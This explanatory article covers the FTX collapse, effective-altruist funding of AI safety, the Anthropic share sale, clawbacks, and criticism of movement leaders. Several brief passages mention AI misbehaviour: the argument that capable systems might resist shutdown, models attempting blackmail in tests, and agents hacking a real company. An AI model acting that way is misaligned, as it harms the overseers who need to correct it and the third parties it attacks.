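# The FTX collapse, effective-altruist funding and the attacks on AI safety advocacy

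## What is effective altruism, and why did it pay for AI safety work?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had spent customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Bankman-Fried was also one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Some of his donations funded AI safety, which is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Since the collapse, critics of that work have asked who pays for it. They turned from Bankman-Fried to Open Philanthropy, a much larger grant-maker in San Francisco that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By September 2026, the Trump administration had joined these critics. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner,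 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, was describing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with ties to the movement.

Effective altruism grew quickly in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and at first focused mostly on malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Its followers try to compare causes before they compare charities. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz finances most of Open Philanthropy's grants, spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts about how to give. Many told her to fund whatever she felt passionate about, but according to Forbes India, she instead settled on three tests: how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and whether money can make real progress. In global health, her grant-makers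 want each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to a person who earns $50,000 a year.

Earning to give is the career advice that made Bankman-Fried famous within the movement. Someone who could work for a charity instead takes a highly paid job and donates much of the salary, on the reasoning that a trader's donations can pay for several charity workers. Bankman-Fried went into finance because of this argument. Others make a more modest commitment, such as the over 8,000 members of Giving What We Can, who have promised at least a tenth of their lifetime income to charity. Members gave $22.7 million in 2021, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant records last updated in January 2025, estimates that only about $1 million a year of their money reaches AI safety. Nearly all the other private money for AI safety came from a handful of very rich people.

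Longtermism is the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a leading moral priority. Its defenders argue that a life matters equally whenever it happens, and that far more people could live in the future than are alive now. They therefore give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many effective altruists are not longtermists, and most of what Tuna and Moskovitz had given by late 2025 went to other causes, with global health receiving the largest share.

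### The arithmetic of an unlikely catastrophe

Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Take a donor with $10 million, and some invented figures. If malaria prevention saves a life for about $5,000, the money saves about 2,000 lives, and the donor can be fairly confident of it. The alternative is research that might slightly lower the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people now alive. Suppose it lowers that chance by one in a million:

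8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected lives

That is four times the malaria figure, even though the research grant will almost certainly make no difference. The two grants break even if the research cuts the risk by one in four million. If the donor is a longtermist and also counts a trillion future people, the same one-in-a-million cut is worth about a million expected lives, and the break-even point drops to roughly one in 500 million.

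The weak point in this argument is the probability, because nobody has measured how much risk $10 million of research removes. A donor who guesses one in a billion instead of one in a million would expect to save only eight people now alive, and would do better to buy malaria nets. The research could also increase the risk. One commenter on the *Overview* argued that some safety research makes AI more useful, and so brings the danger closer. Philosophers have also long objected that, with a large enough prize, this kind of calculation lets any tiny probability outweigh any certain good. Many effective altruists reply that they don't think the probability is tiny. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten in his book *The Precipice* (2020). On that figure, a one-in-a-million cut means removing one part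 in 100,000 of the danger, which sounds less far-fetched but is still a guess.

### The case for AI risk

In outline, the argument that these donors accepted runs as follows.

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that match or beat people at most intellectual work, and they may succeed within years or decades.
2. Customers will want such systems to pursue goals on their own, with little supervision, because that saves the most labour.
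3. Developers shape a system's behaviour through training. They do not write its goals line by line, and they have no dependable way to check that it will behave as intended in situations the training did not cover.
4. A capable system with the wrong goals would usually do better at them by avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, so it might resist correction.
5. If people lost control of enough such systems they might never regain it, and many or all of them might die. Spending money now to lower that chance is therefore worthwhile.

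A shorter argument for the same conclusion is based on misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help make a biological weapon. It doesn't depend on step 2 or step 4.

The first four steps do not depend on longtermism. They are claims about technology and business, which someone unconcerned with the far future can accept or reject on the evidence. The fifth also holds without longtermism if the disaster could come within the lifetime of people now alive and its probability is not minute. Longtermism affects priorities by leading donors to rank AI above malaria even when they think the danger small or remote, and to consider extinction far worse than a disaster that kills most people but leaves survivors to rebuild.

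The case for the first large grants, made around 2015 to 2017, rested almost wholly on theory. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges this and argues that evidence has since arrived: OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the company's own "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and other models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. In 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and hacked Hugging Face, a real company, over several days. Coefficient Giving was asking other donors for money, so it had an incentive to pick alarming cases. The blackmail tests and the hack are still relevant to steps 3 and 4, though they don't establish how likely step 5 is.

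### The funders

**Open Philanthropy** grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. They gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The *Overview* counts about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2017, about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given.

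The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. These totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", with fieldbuilding meaning training and recruiting people. The dispute over AI safety advocacy is largely about Washington, but that description does not mention policy, so the totals may leave out grants like those that supported the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists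 in congressional offices.

**Jaan Tallinn**, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has been the steadiest other donor. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024 across all his causes. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with about $2 million. According to the *Overview*, the fund provided about $30 million for AI safety in 2023. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in grants, with Tallinn as the only funder. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by what they do and assigns about $29 million, or 86%, to AI.

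The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an unusual procedure for choosing grants. Twelve evaluators each estimate how much good they think each additional dollar would do at each applicant, Tallinn states how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software turns the answers into recommendations that he can still adjust. The money was Tallinn's alone until 2026, when the fund announced a main round of $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its own estimate, and named Moskovitz, the field's other leading donor, alongside Tallinn as the source of many of the grants.

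**The Future of Life Institute**, founded in 2014, both makes grants and campaigns in its own name. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated a volatile token holding that the *Overview* values at $665 million. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item on a crypto exchange's site, reports Buterin as saying that the institute cashed the tokens out for around $500 million, when he had expected $10–25 million at most. He also said that he is no longer closely aligned with the institute because it moved towards cultural and political advocacy around AI. The institute's accounts show $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022 and $9.9 million in 2023, with about $5 million a year for its own programmes. The grants line does not separate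 AI from other causes, so the 2022 figure is not a measure of AI safety spending.

**The Future Fund**, the grant-making arm of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, operated only from February to November 2022. The *Overview* estimates that it awarded about $32 million to AI safety up to August of that year.

### How much came from one source?

No register records the field's income, so any figure is an estimate. The simplest method is to add up the grants from organisations that give every year and calculate the largest one's share.

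The *Overview* lists 2023 funding of $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists about $554 million for 2025, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving. The next largest funders were Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, at $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, at $30 million. Replacing the bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving with the organization's own figure of $351 million lowers its share of the total by only two or three percentage points.

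The 2021 total is harder to estimate. Open Philanthropy's cumulative total works out to about $45 million a year on average, and $10 million is a reasonable estimate for the two smaller funds. But Open Philanthropy records multi-year grants in the year it makes them, including $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, so the true figure for that year could be well above the average.

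| Year | Largest funder | Standing grant-makers together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $45M (multi-year average) | about $55M | about 80% |
| 2023 | $46M | about $80M | 57% |
| 2025 | $351–400M | $505–554M | about 70% |

These shares are not comparable enough to show a trend. The *Overview* counts only work on risks from highly advanced AI, while the 2025 figures include security and fieldbuilding, and the 2025 list counts some money twice because one fund gives to another. The 2021 figure is the least certain. Two large cryptocurrency gifts that year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, came to almost $20 million, and including them would lower the share to about 60%. Including all of Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute would lower it to below 10%.

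The table also leaves out all non-philanthropic funding, including government money. The *Overview* estimates that safety teams at four AI companies cost about $32 million in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million), based on guessed team sizes multiplied by salaries and doubled for overheads. Adding those teams, two $10 million grant schemes that AI companies announced that year, and academic and individual money reduces Open Philanthropy's share for 2023 to about a third. The UK government alone announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, more than all the standing grant-makers together gave that year, though this was a pledge and not a year's spending.

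A comparison by Coefficient Giving implies a smaller share still. Its 2025 appeal said philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies an AI safety total of $450–750 million, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 is 22% to 37%. This share probably differs from the others because the figures cover different things. The $168 million may omit policy grants, and the larger total may include a good deal that the other counts do not. Even so, the same appeal describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. Broadly, one couple supplied most of the money that independent AI safety organisations could apply for, but a much smaller part of all spending on AI safety.

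### Why so few others paid

Some of the concentration follows from the method, because a donor who succeeds in finding neglected problems will end up funding causes with few other donors. Most philanthropists choose causes close to their own lives. In 2015, AI risk had no patients, victims or measurable results to show them, only an argument about machines that did not exist. Even someone who took the argument seriously could think that governments or the AI companies should pay.

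Few foundations employ the specialists needed to judge proposals in alignment research, which further narrowed the field of funders. The *Funder bulletin* counts 70 full-time staff on AI safety at Coefficient Giving and no more than 13 at any other funder. Even at Coefficient Giving, a shortage of people to find and assess projects apparently now limits grantmaking more than a lack of money does, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from its staff.

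Politics deterred other donors and also limited where Good Ventures could give. Coefficient Giving's appeal says that some conservative groups working on AI policy "may not be a good fit" for Good Ventures, and that right-of-centre and European groups do better with funders recognisably like themselves. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post on the gaps that Open Philanthropy left, adds that more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence, and that foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Many grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source. Coefficient Giving claims that an outside donor's dollar can therefore do two to five times as much good as Good Ventures' next dollar. The claim is a sales pitch, but in making it Coefficient Giving also admits that dependence on one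 donor was weakening the groups it funded.

The pool of funders is now widening. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grant-making bodies since the beginning of 2023. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) says that Coefficient Giving, which he runs, directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. The *Funder bulletin*'s forecasts for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, of which Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would be 56%. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the third-largest entry at $250 million.

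## How much FTX money reached AI safety, and what became of it?

Bankman-Fried's fraud involved two companies he controlled. FTX held customers' deposits, and Alameda Research, his hedge fund, traded and invested. Three of his deputies testified after pleading guilty that he told them to cover Alameda's shortfalls with FTX customers' money, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. A run on deposits exposed a gap of about $8 billion, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A year later a Manhattan jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. According to Associated Press' *Appeals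 court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), the judges wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments.

### The $530 million

The best-known figure for FTX's spending on AI comes from The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022), published a few weeks after the bankruptcy. Its subheading said that he and his colleagues had spent over $530 million on fighting AI's dangers. But that total covered money given or promised, as grants or investments, to more than 70 AI-related organisations, not all of which worked on safety. About $500 million of it bought shares in one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

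$530 million − $500 million = $30 million

One investment therefore accounts for about 94% of the total. The remaining 6%, about $30 million, averages less than half a million dollars for each of the other organisations. Both starting figures are rounded, and "more than $530 million" could mean a few million more. Still, $30 million is close to the $32 million that the *Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates the Future Fund awarded to AI safety up to August 2022, although the two counts cover slightly different things.

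FTX and Alameda spent $500 million on shares in Anthropic, at first about 13.5% of the company. They could sell that stake later, and its value depended on how well Anthropic did as a business, whereas a donor who makes a grant has nothing to sell. A grant recipient also spends the money on an agreed purpose, while Anthropic could spend it on whatever it needed, including the computing power to train more capable models.

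Some of the Anthropic investment could arguably still count as safety money. Anthropic's founders presented it as a more careful developer than its rivals, and it employs many safety researchers. An investor worried about AI might have bought the shares for that reason, but he would also have been paying to build the technology that worried him. Fortune (2022) distinguished between the two purposes in the week of the collapse, describing Bankman-Fried as a major donor both to projects trying to create extremely powerful AI and to projects on AI safety. About $30 million of FTX money went to independent safety researchers and campaigners.

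### Promised and paid

Even that figure includes money that was only promised. The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was only one of its causes. To find projects quickly enough to spend on that scale, staff chose some grants themselves and invited applications from the public. They also gave outside people budgets from which to recommend grants, a method known as regranting.

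The *Overview*'s $32 million estimate counts awards rather than payments. Funders often pay large grants in instalments, so a grantee could have had a signed agreement in November 2022 but received little or none of the money. Some of the larger sums did arrive. In 2022, FTX transferred at least $6.5 million, about a fifth of the estimate, to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The Alignment Research Center, a smaller research group, received $1.25 million.

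The fund's team resigned in the week that FTX failed. The five people who signed the resignation letter included Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded the grants. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some individual grantees had been counting on the money for rent. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered grantees emergency funding of less than $10,000 each.

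### The sale of the Anthropic shares

The Anthropic shares were much easier to recover than the grants. They belonged to the FTX estate, which gathers the bankrupt company's assets and pays its creditors. By early 2024 the estate's stake had shrunk to about 7.8% of Anthropic because the company had issued new shares to later investors, but the AI boom had made the estate's shares far more valuable. The Delaware bankruptcy court approved a sale that February, after the estate compromised with a group of customers who had objected, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported.

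The estate sold its Anthropic shares in two rounds, both at about $30 a share. In March it agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to court documents cited in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought $500 million of them, Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, bought $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity bought $50 million. A few months later, the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for more than $452 million. The venture capital firm G Squared bought the largest block, for about $135 million, Bitcoinist reported. The two rounds raised about $1.34 billion in total, or 2.7 times what FTX and Alameda had paid.

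That money went to FTX's creditors. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to distribute between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, so the Anthropic sale supplied 8% or 9% of the pool. Blockworks' *Judge approves FTX bankruptcy plan* reported that 98% of non-governmental creditors would get at least 118% of their claims in cash. The plan valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers who had held bitcoin on the exchange missed the later rise in its price. Many would have preferred to get their coins back, but the estate said that buying enough cryptocurrency to return them would have been expensive and could have driven prices up.

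The sale looked far worse after Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian financial site, cites an estimate that the stake would have been worth about $43.3 billion at the first day's closing price, about 32 times what the estate sold it for. The shares closed at $97.17, so 44.5 million of them would be worth only $4.3 billion, and the estimate can only be right if each share sold in 2024 had since become ten. It also leaves out taxes, limits on when large holders can sell, and the drop in price that such a large sale would cause. The estate could hardly have waited anyway, since its creditors had already been without their money for over a year.

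Bankman-Fried has tried to use the investment in his defence. In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to take his case, claiming that Kaplan, the trial judge, had wrongly stopped him from arguing that FTX had enough money to repay its users. Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall*, a repost of a newspaper article, recalls Kaplan's answer to such arguments. Kaplan compared him to a thief who wins by betting his loot in Las Vegas. The winnings might help repay the victims, but the thief still took their money without asking.

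### Getting the grants back

The estate had to pursue recipients to recover grants. US bankruptcy law lets an estate demand the return of some payments a company made in the two years before it failed, known as a clawback, and state laws often extend the period to four years. A supplier can usually defend itself by showing that it provided goods or services of similar value. A charity that received a gift has a weaker defence, even if it acted in good faith, because it gave the company nothing that creditors can use.

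Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, made the largest known settlement of any effective altruist group with the FTX estate. The charities were then the legal home of several of the movement's main organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (December 2023) reports that they paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves $22.54 million for the American one. Some of the money came from other donors, who had agreed to this use of their gifts. A commenter on the announcement, citing the settlement filing, noted that Effective Ventures had kept its FTX money from before 2022, about a tenth of the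 total.

Much of this money wasn't for AI safety. Effective Ventures' projects also recruited people to the wider movement and encouraged them to give to charity. Its $26.8 million and the money paid to the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center add up to about $34.5 million. The New York Times figure leaves $30 million for everyone except Anthropic, so the newspaper almost certainly didn't count all of Effective Ventures' money as spending on AI.

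Soon after the collapse, the Alignment Research Center volunteered to return its grant. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set aside the full $1.25 million until it knew how to return it responsibly. It called the decision easy because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. In a 2024 update, it reported that it had returned the grant to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

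On 25 October 2023, FTX asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena ordering the Center for AI Safety to hand over information about the $6.5 million and any related contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX was investigating transfers made before the bankruptcy. A motion like this is an early step in tracing money and does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. It also doesn't establish whether the center later returned any of the money.

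Recipients outside AI faced the same demands. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University said in September 2023 it would return its FTX gifts in full, after the estate valued them at about $5.5 million in a lawsuit. Bankman-Fried's parents had both taught at Stanford's law school.

Small grantees had a harder choice than Stanford, because many had already spent the money on living costs while they did the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued within days of the bankruptcy that people who had done the work they were paid for had no moral duty to return their pay. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for helping the estate recover grants. The size of a grant probably mattered more than either argument. Another commenter on the Effective Ventures announcement pointed out that the estate's lawyers charged up to $2,000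 an hour, which made small grants a poor target. The whole $32 million that the Future Fund awarded to AI safety was about 0.2% of what the estate had available to distribute, so recovering all of it would have made almost no difference to an individual customer.

### Did any recipient know about the fraud?

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check the work. But Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, publicly confirmed the finding.

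Better evidence comes from the trial, which Effective Ventures did not control. According to Halperin, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, the three executives who pleaded guilty and testified for the government, said that only they and Bankman-Fried had known about the fraud. Cooperating witnesses usually hope for a lighter sentence, so these three had a reason to name anyone else they could. Their testimony also covers the other grant recipients, including the AI safety groups, which the Mintz investigation did not examine.

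It is more disputed whether people in the movement had reason to distrust Bankman-Fried before 2022. A group of employees left Alameda in 2018, and some of them argued over what had happened in comments under the Future Fund team's resignation letter. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends in that group, wrote that staff had complained of extreme risks and of no clear separation between investors' money and Alameda's own. He believed the story had circulated widely among the movement's leaders and reached some members of the Future Fund, but said he was not accusing them of knowing about fraud. One former employee replied that parts of this account were inaccurate and that there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Another, who had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried, recalled his "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards" and admitted to having had one of the most negative views of him at the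 time. These are recollections of events four years earlier, some second-hand, posted in the middle of a scandal. They make it plausible that people were warned, but not that they could have foreseen the theft of customers' deposits.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, examined how the British part of Effective Ventures was run. One of the charity's trustees was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The commission found that these roles sometimes made it unclear whether the two were acting for the charity or for its donor. The charity gave its trustees no formal training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose them. The commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, and concluded that the trustees had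 acted quickly to protect its money once FTX failed. Both trustees with FTX roles resigned during the inquiry.

### What the field lost, and who replaced it

There is no good total for AI safety funding in 2022. By the estimates given earlier, the standing grant-makers gave about $55 million in 2021 and $80 million in 2023. If their 2022 total fell between the two, the Future Fund's $32 million was between 29% and 37% of all the money grant-makers awarded that year. Its share of the money received was probably lower, because some awards were never paid. On the other hand, the *Overview*'s estimate stops in August, and the fund continued for about two more months.

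The field also lost the money it had expected in later years, which was probably the greater loss. Bankman-Fried's fortune was estimated at $24 billion before the bankruptcy, and his fund's minimum giving target for 2022, across all its causes, was more than the whole field of AI safety received in a typical year. Organisations could reasonably have expected a second donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy. After November 2022 they had only Open Philanthropy, and they depended more on Moskovitz and Tuna than they had expected.

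The Alignment Research Center is the clearest case of one funder replacing another. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded the center $1.25 million, exactly the amount of FTX money the center had just decided to give up. Open Philanthropy's grant page describes the award as general support over two years and does not mention FTX, but the matching amount and date make coincidence seem unlikely.

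Most of the new money for AI safety in 2023 seems to have come from funders other than Open Philanthropy, whose $46 million that year was close to its average over several years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund grew from perhaps $10 million together in 2021 to about $34 million in 2023, an increase equal to three-quarters of the $32 million the Future Fund had awarded. Most of that was Tallinn's money, given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The 2021 figures are rough, so this comparison only suggests that Tallinn at first did more than Open Philanthropy to replace the lost funding. Open Philanthropy's big increase came later, and at its 2025 rate it would have given $32 million in less than five weeks.

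## Did Bankman-Fried's fraud count against the case for AI risk?

Nine days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it, blamed the fraud on longtermism. Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, said the only surprise was that the results hadn't been worse. Vice wrote that Bankman-Fried had made longtermism "part of FTX's DNA". At the end of November, Wired published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models. Gebru argued that effective altruism's donors, including Bankman-Fried, were steering AI research.

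Critics in that first year often ran three claims together:

- Bankman-Fried stole the money, so the AI safety work it paid for is tainted.
- Effective altruism's leaders trusted a fraudster, so their judgement about AI is poor.
- The reasoning that excused the fraud is also the reasoning behind the fear of AI.

Any of these could be true while the other two are false, and the evidence for them is very different.

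### Gebru, Torres and "TESCREAL"

Gebru's dislike of effective altruism predates FTX. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Torres, she recalls an acquaintance explaining the case for AI risk to her more than ten years earlier. The acquaintance argued that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important problem in the world, because so many people might live in the future. She found this ridiculous, but the people who believed it were then on the fringe of AI research, so she could avoid them. By 2023 they were funding and running some of the field's largest companies. Her example was Anthropic, which she said had received most of its money from Bankman-Fried.

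She also thinks the doctrine suits billionaires, because they can follow it by trying to save humanity, without giving up their wealth or treating their workers better. She described people who are already being harmed: Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months in the job, and artists whose work AI companies had taken without permission.

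Gebru and Torres invented the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper about the origins of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They kept having to explain that the same few people belonged to several movements at once. Nick Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The letters stand for:

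- **Transhumanism**, the use of technology to enhance human beings radically
- **Extropianism**, the first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that a self-improving machine will quickly far surpass us
- **Cosmism**, which in its modern form hopes to colonise space and re-engineer the universe
- **Rationalism**, a movement that tries to train people to reason better
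- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**

The finished paper came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, gives the paper's thesis that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. As evidence, Torres points to early twentieth-century eugenicists who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Some of them went on to develop transhumanism, which would improve people until they were no longer human. Torres also found prominent longtermists approvingly citing Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist.

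Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether we can learn anything from the label about the people it covers. The label does describe a real social network, and it helps explain why anyone wanted to build AGI. It is much less useful for deciding whether AGI would be dangerous. Torres divides the movement into accelerationists and "doomers", who share a vision of utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. The dispute over AI risk is about that probability, and we can't learn which group is right about it from the origins they share.

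### Does stolen money taint the work?

FTX's customers paid for the Future Fund's grants without agreeing to. That gave recipients a strong reason to return the money, and some did, but the source of the money doesn't affect whether their findings were correct. If a grantee used FTX money for an experiment, another laboratory could repeat it with legitimate funding and should get the same result.

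The main arguments about AI risk also came before the money. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020, while the Future Fund opened only in February 2022. Bankman-Fried's wealth may have helped the ideas spread. In August 2022 he hosted a dinner for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* at a New York restaurant where the tasting menu cost $438. But the book had plenty of other publicity. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, by Alice Crary, a philosopher hostile to the movement, lists a New Yorker profile, a Time cover and an appearance on The Daily Show.

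Other critics had a better complaint, that too few people controlled the money. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, warned that the movement could end up as "a lab and playground for wealthy donors". This complaint would hold just as well if FTX had been an honest business, and it applies to Moskovitz and Tuna, who committed no fraud. It concerns which research gets done and who gets to do it.

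### What the leaders had heard

The claim about poor judgement has much better evidence. Most of it comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a March 2023 investigation that drew on internal documents and interviews with seven people.

Alameda began in 2017 as an effective altruist project. Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to donate half of the profits. Two donors from the movement supplied the first capital. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

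Within months, the managers had turned against Bankman-Fried. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. In April 2018 four executives confronted him and offered to buy him out. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and warned that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to leave, so they resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

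Before and after that meeting, according to four people who knew of the discussions, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the movement's leaders: MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. Mac Aulay and the others described Bankman-Fried as dishonest and said he'd had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill personally. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bouscal said that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call, but she was relying on what Mac Aulay told her straight afterwards, and the two were close friends who had once dated.

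Some of the leaders clearly took the matter seriously. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already reported an internal argument about him. He left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the centre wouldn't tell TIME why. Yet when Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022, while buying Twitter, whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill texted, "Very much so!" That year the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill.

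After the collapse, MacAskill said publicly that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that Bankman-Fried had betrayed him, FTX's customers and its employees. The people who had tried to warn MacAskill found this hard to accept. One told TIME that it was "the same thing. All of the same problems." MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while a law firm was investigating, and Karnofsky didn't reply.

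In their defence, nobody had warned them of a crime. The former employees told TIME that they had no proof of lawbreaking in 2018 and never imagined a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, after these employees had left. Mintz's investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. But people who had heard that Bankman-Fried was a liar may still have been wrong to let him become one of the movement's two largest donors and its public face.

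Professional investors also misjudged Bankman-Fried, and lost $1.7 billion. This is only a weak defense of MacAskill, because most of them presumably hadn't heard from Bankman-Fried's former colleagues.

People who misjudge a friend's honesty can still be good at judging a machine's behaviour. But effective altruists ask the public to act on early and uncertain signs of disaster, and in 2018 their leaders had such signs about Bankman-Fried and seem to have discounted them. One former colleague of MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so wealthy.

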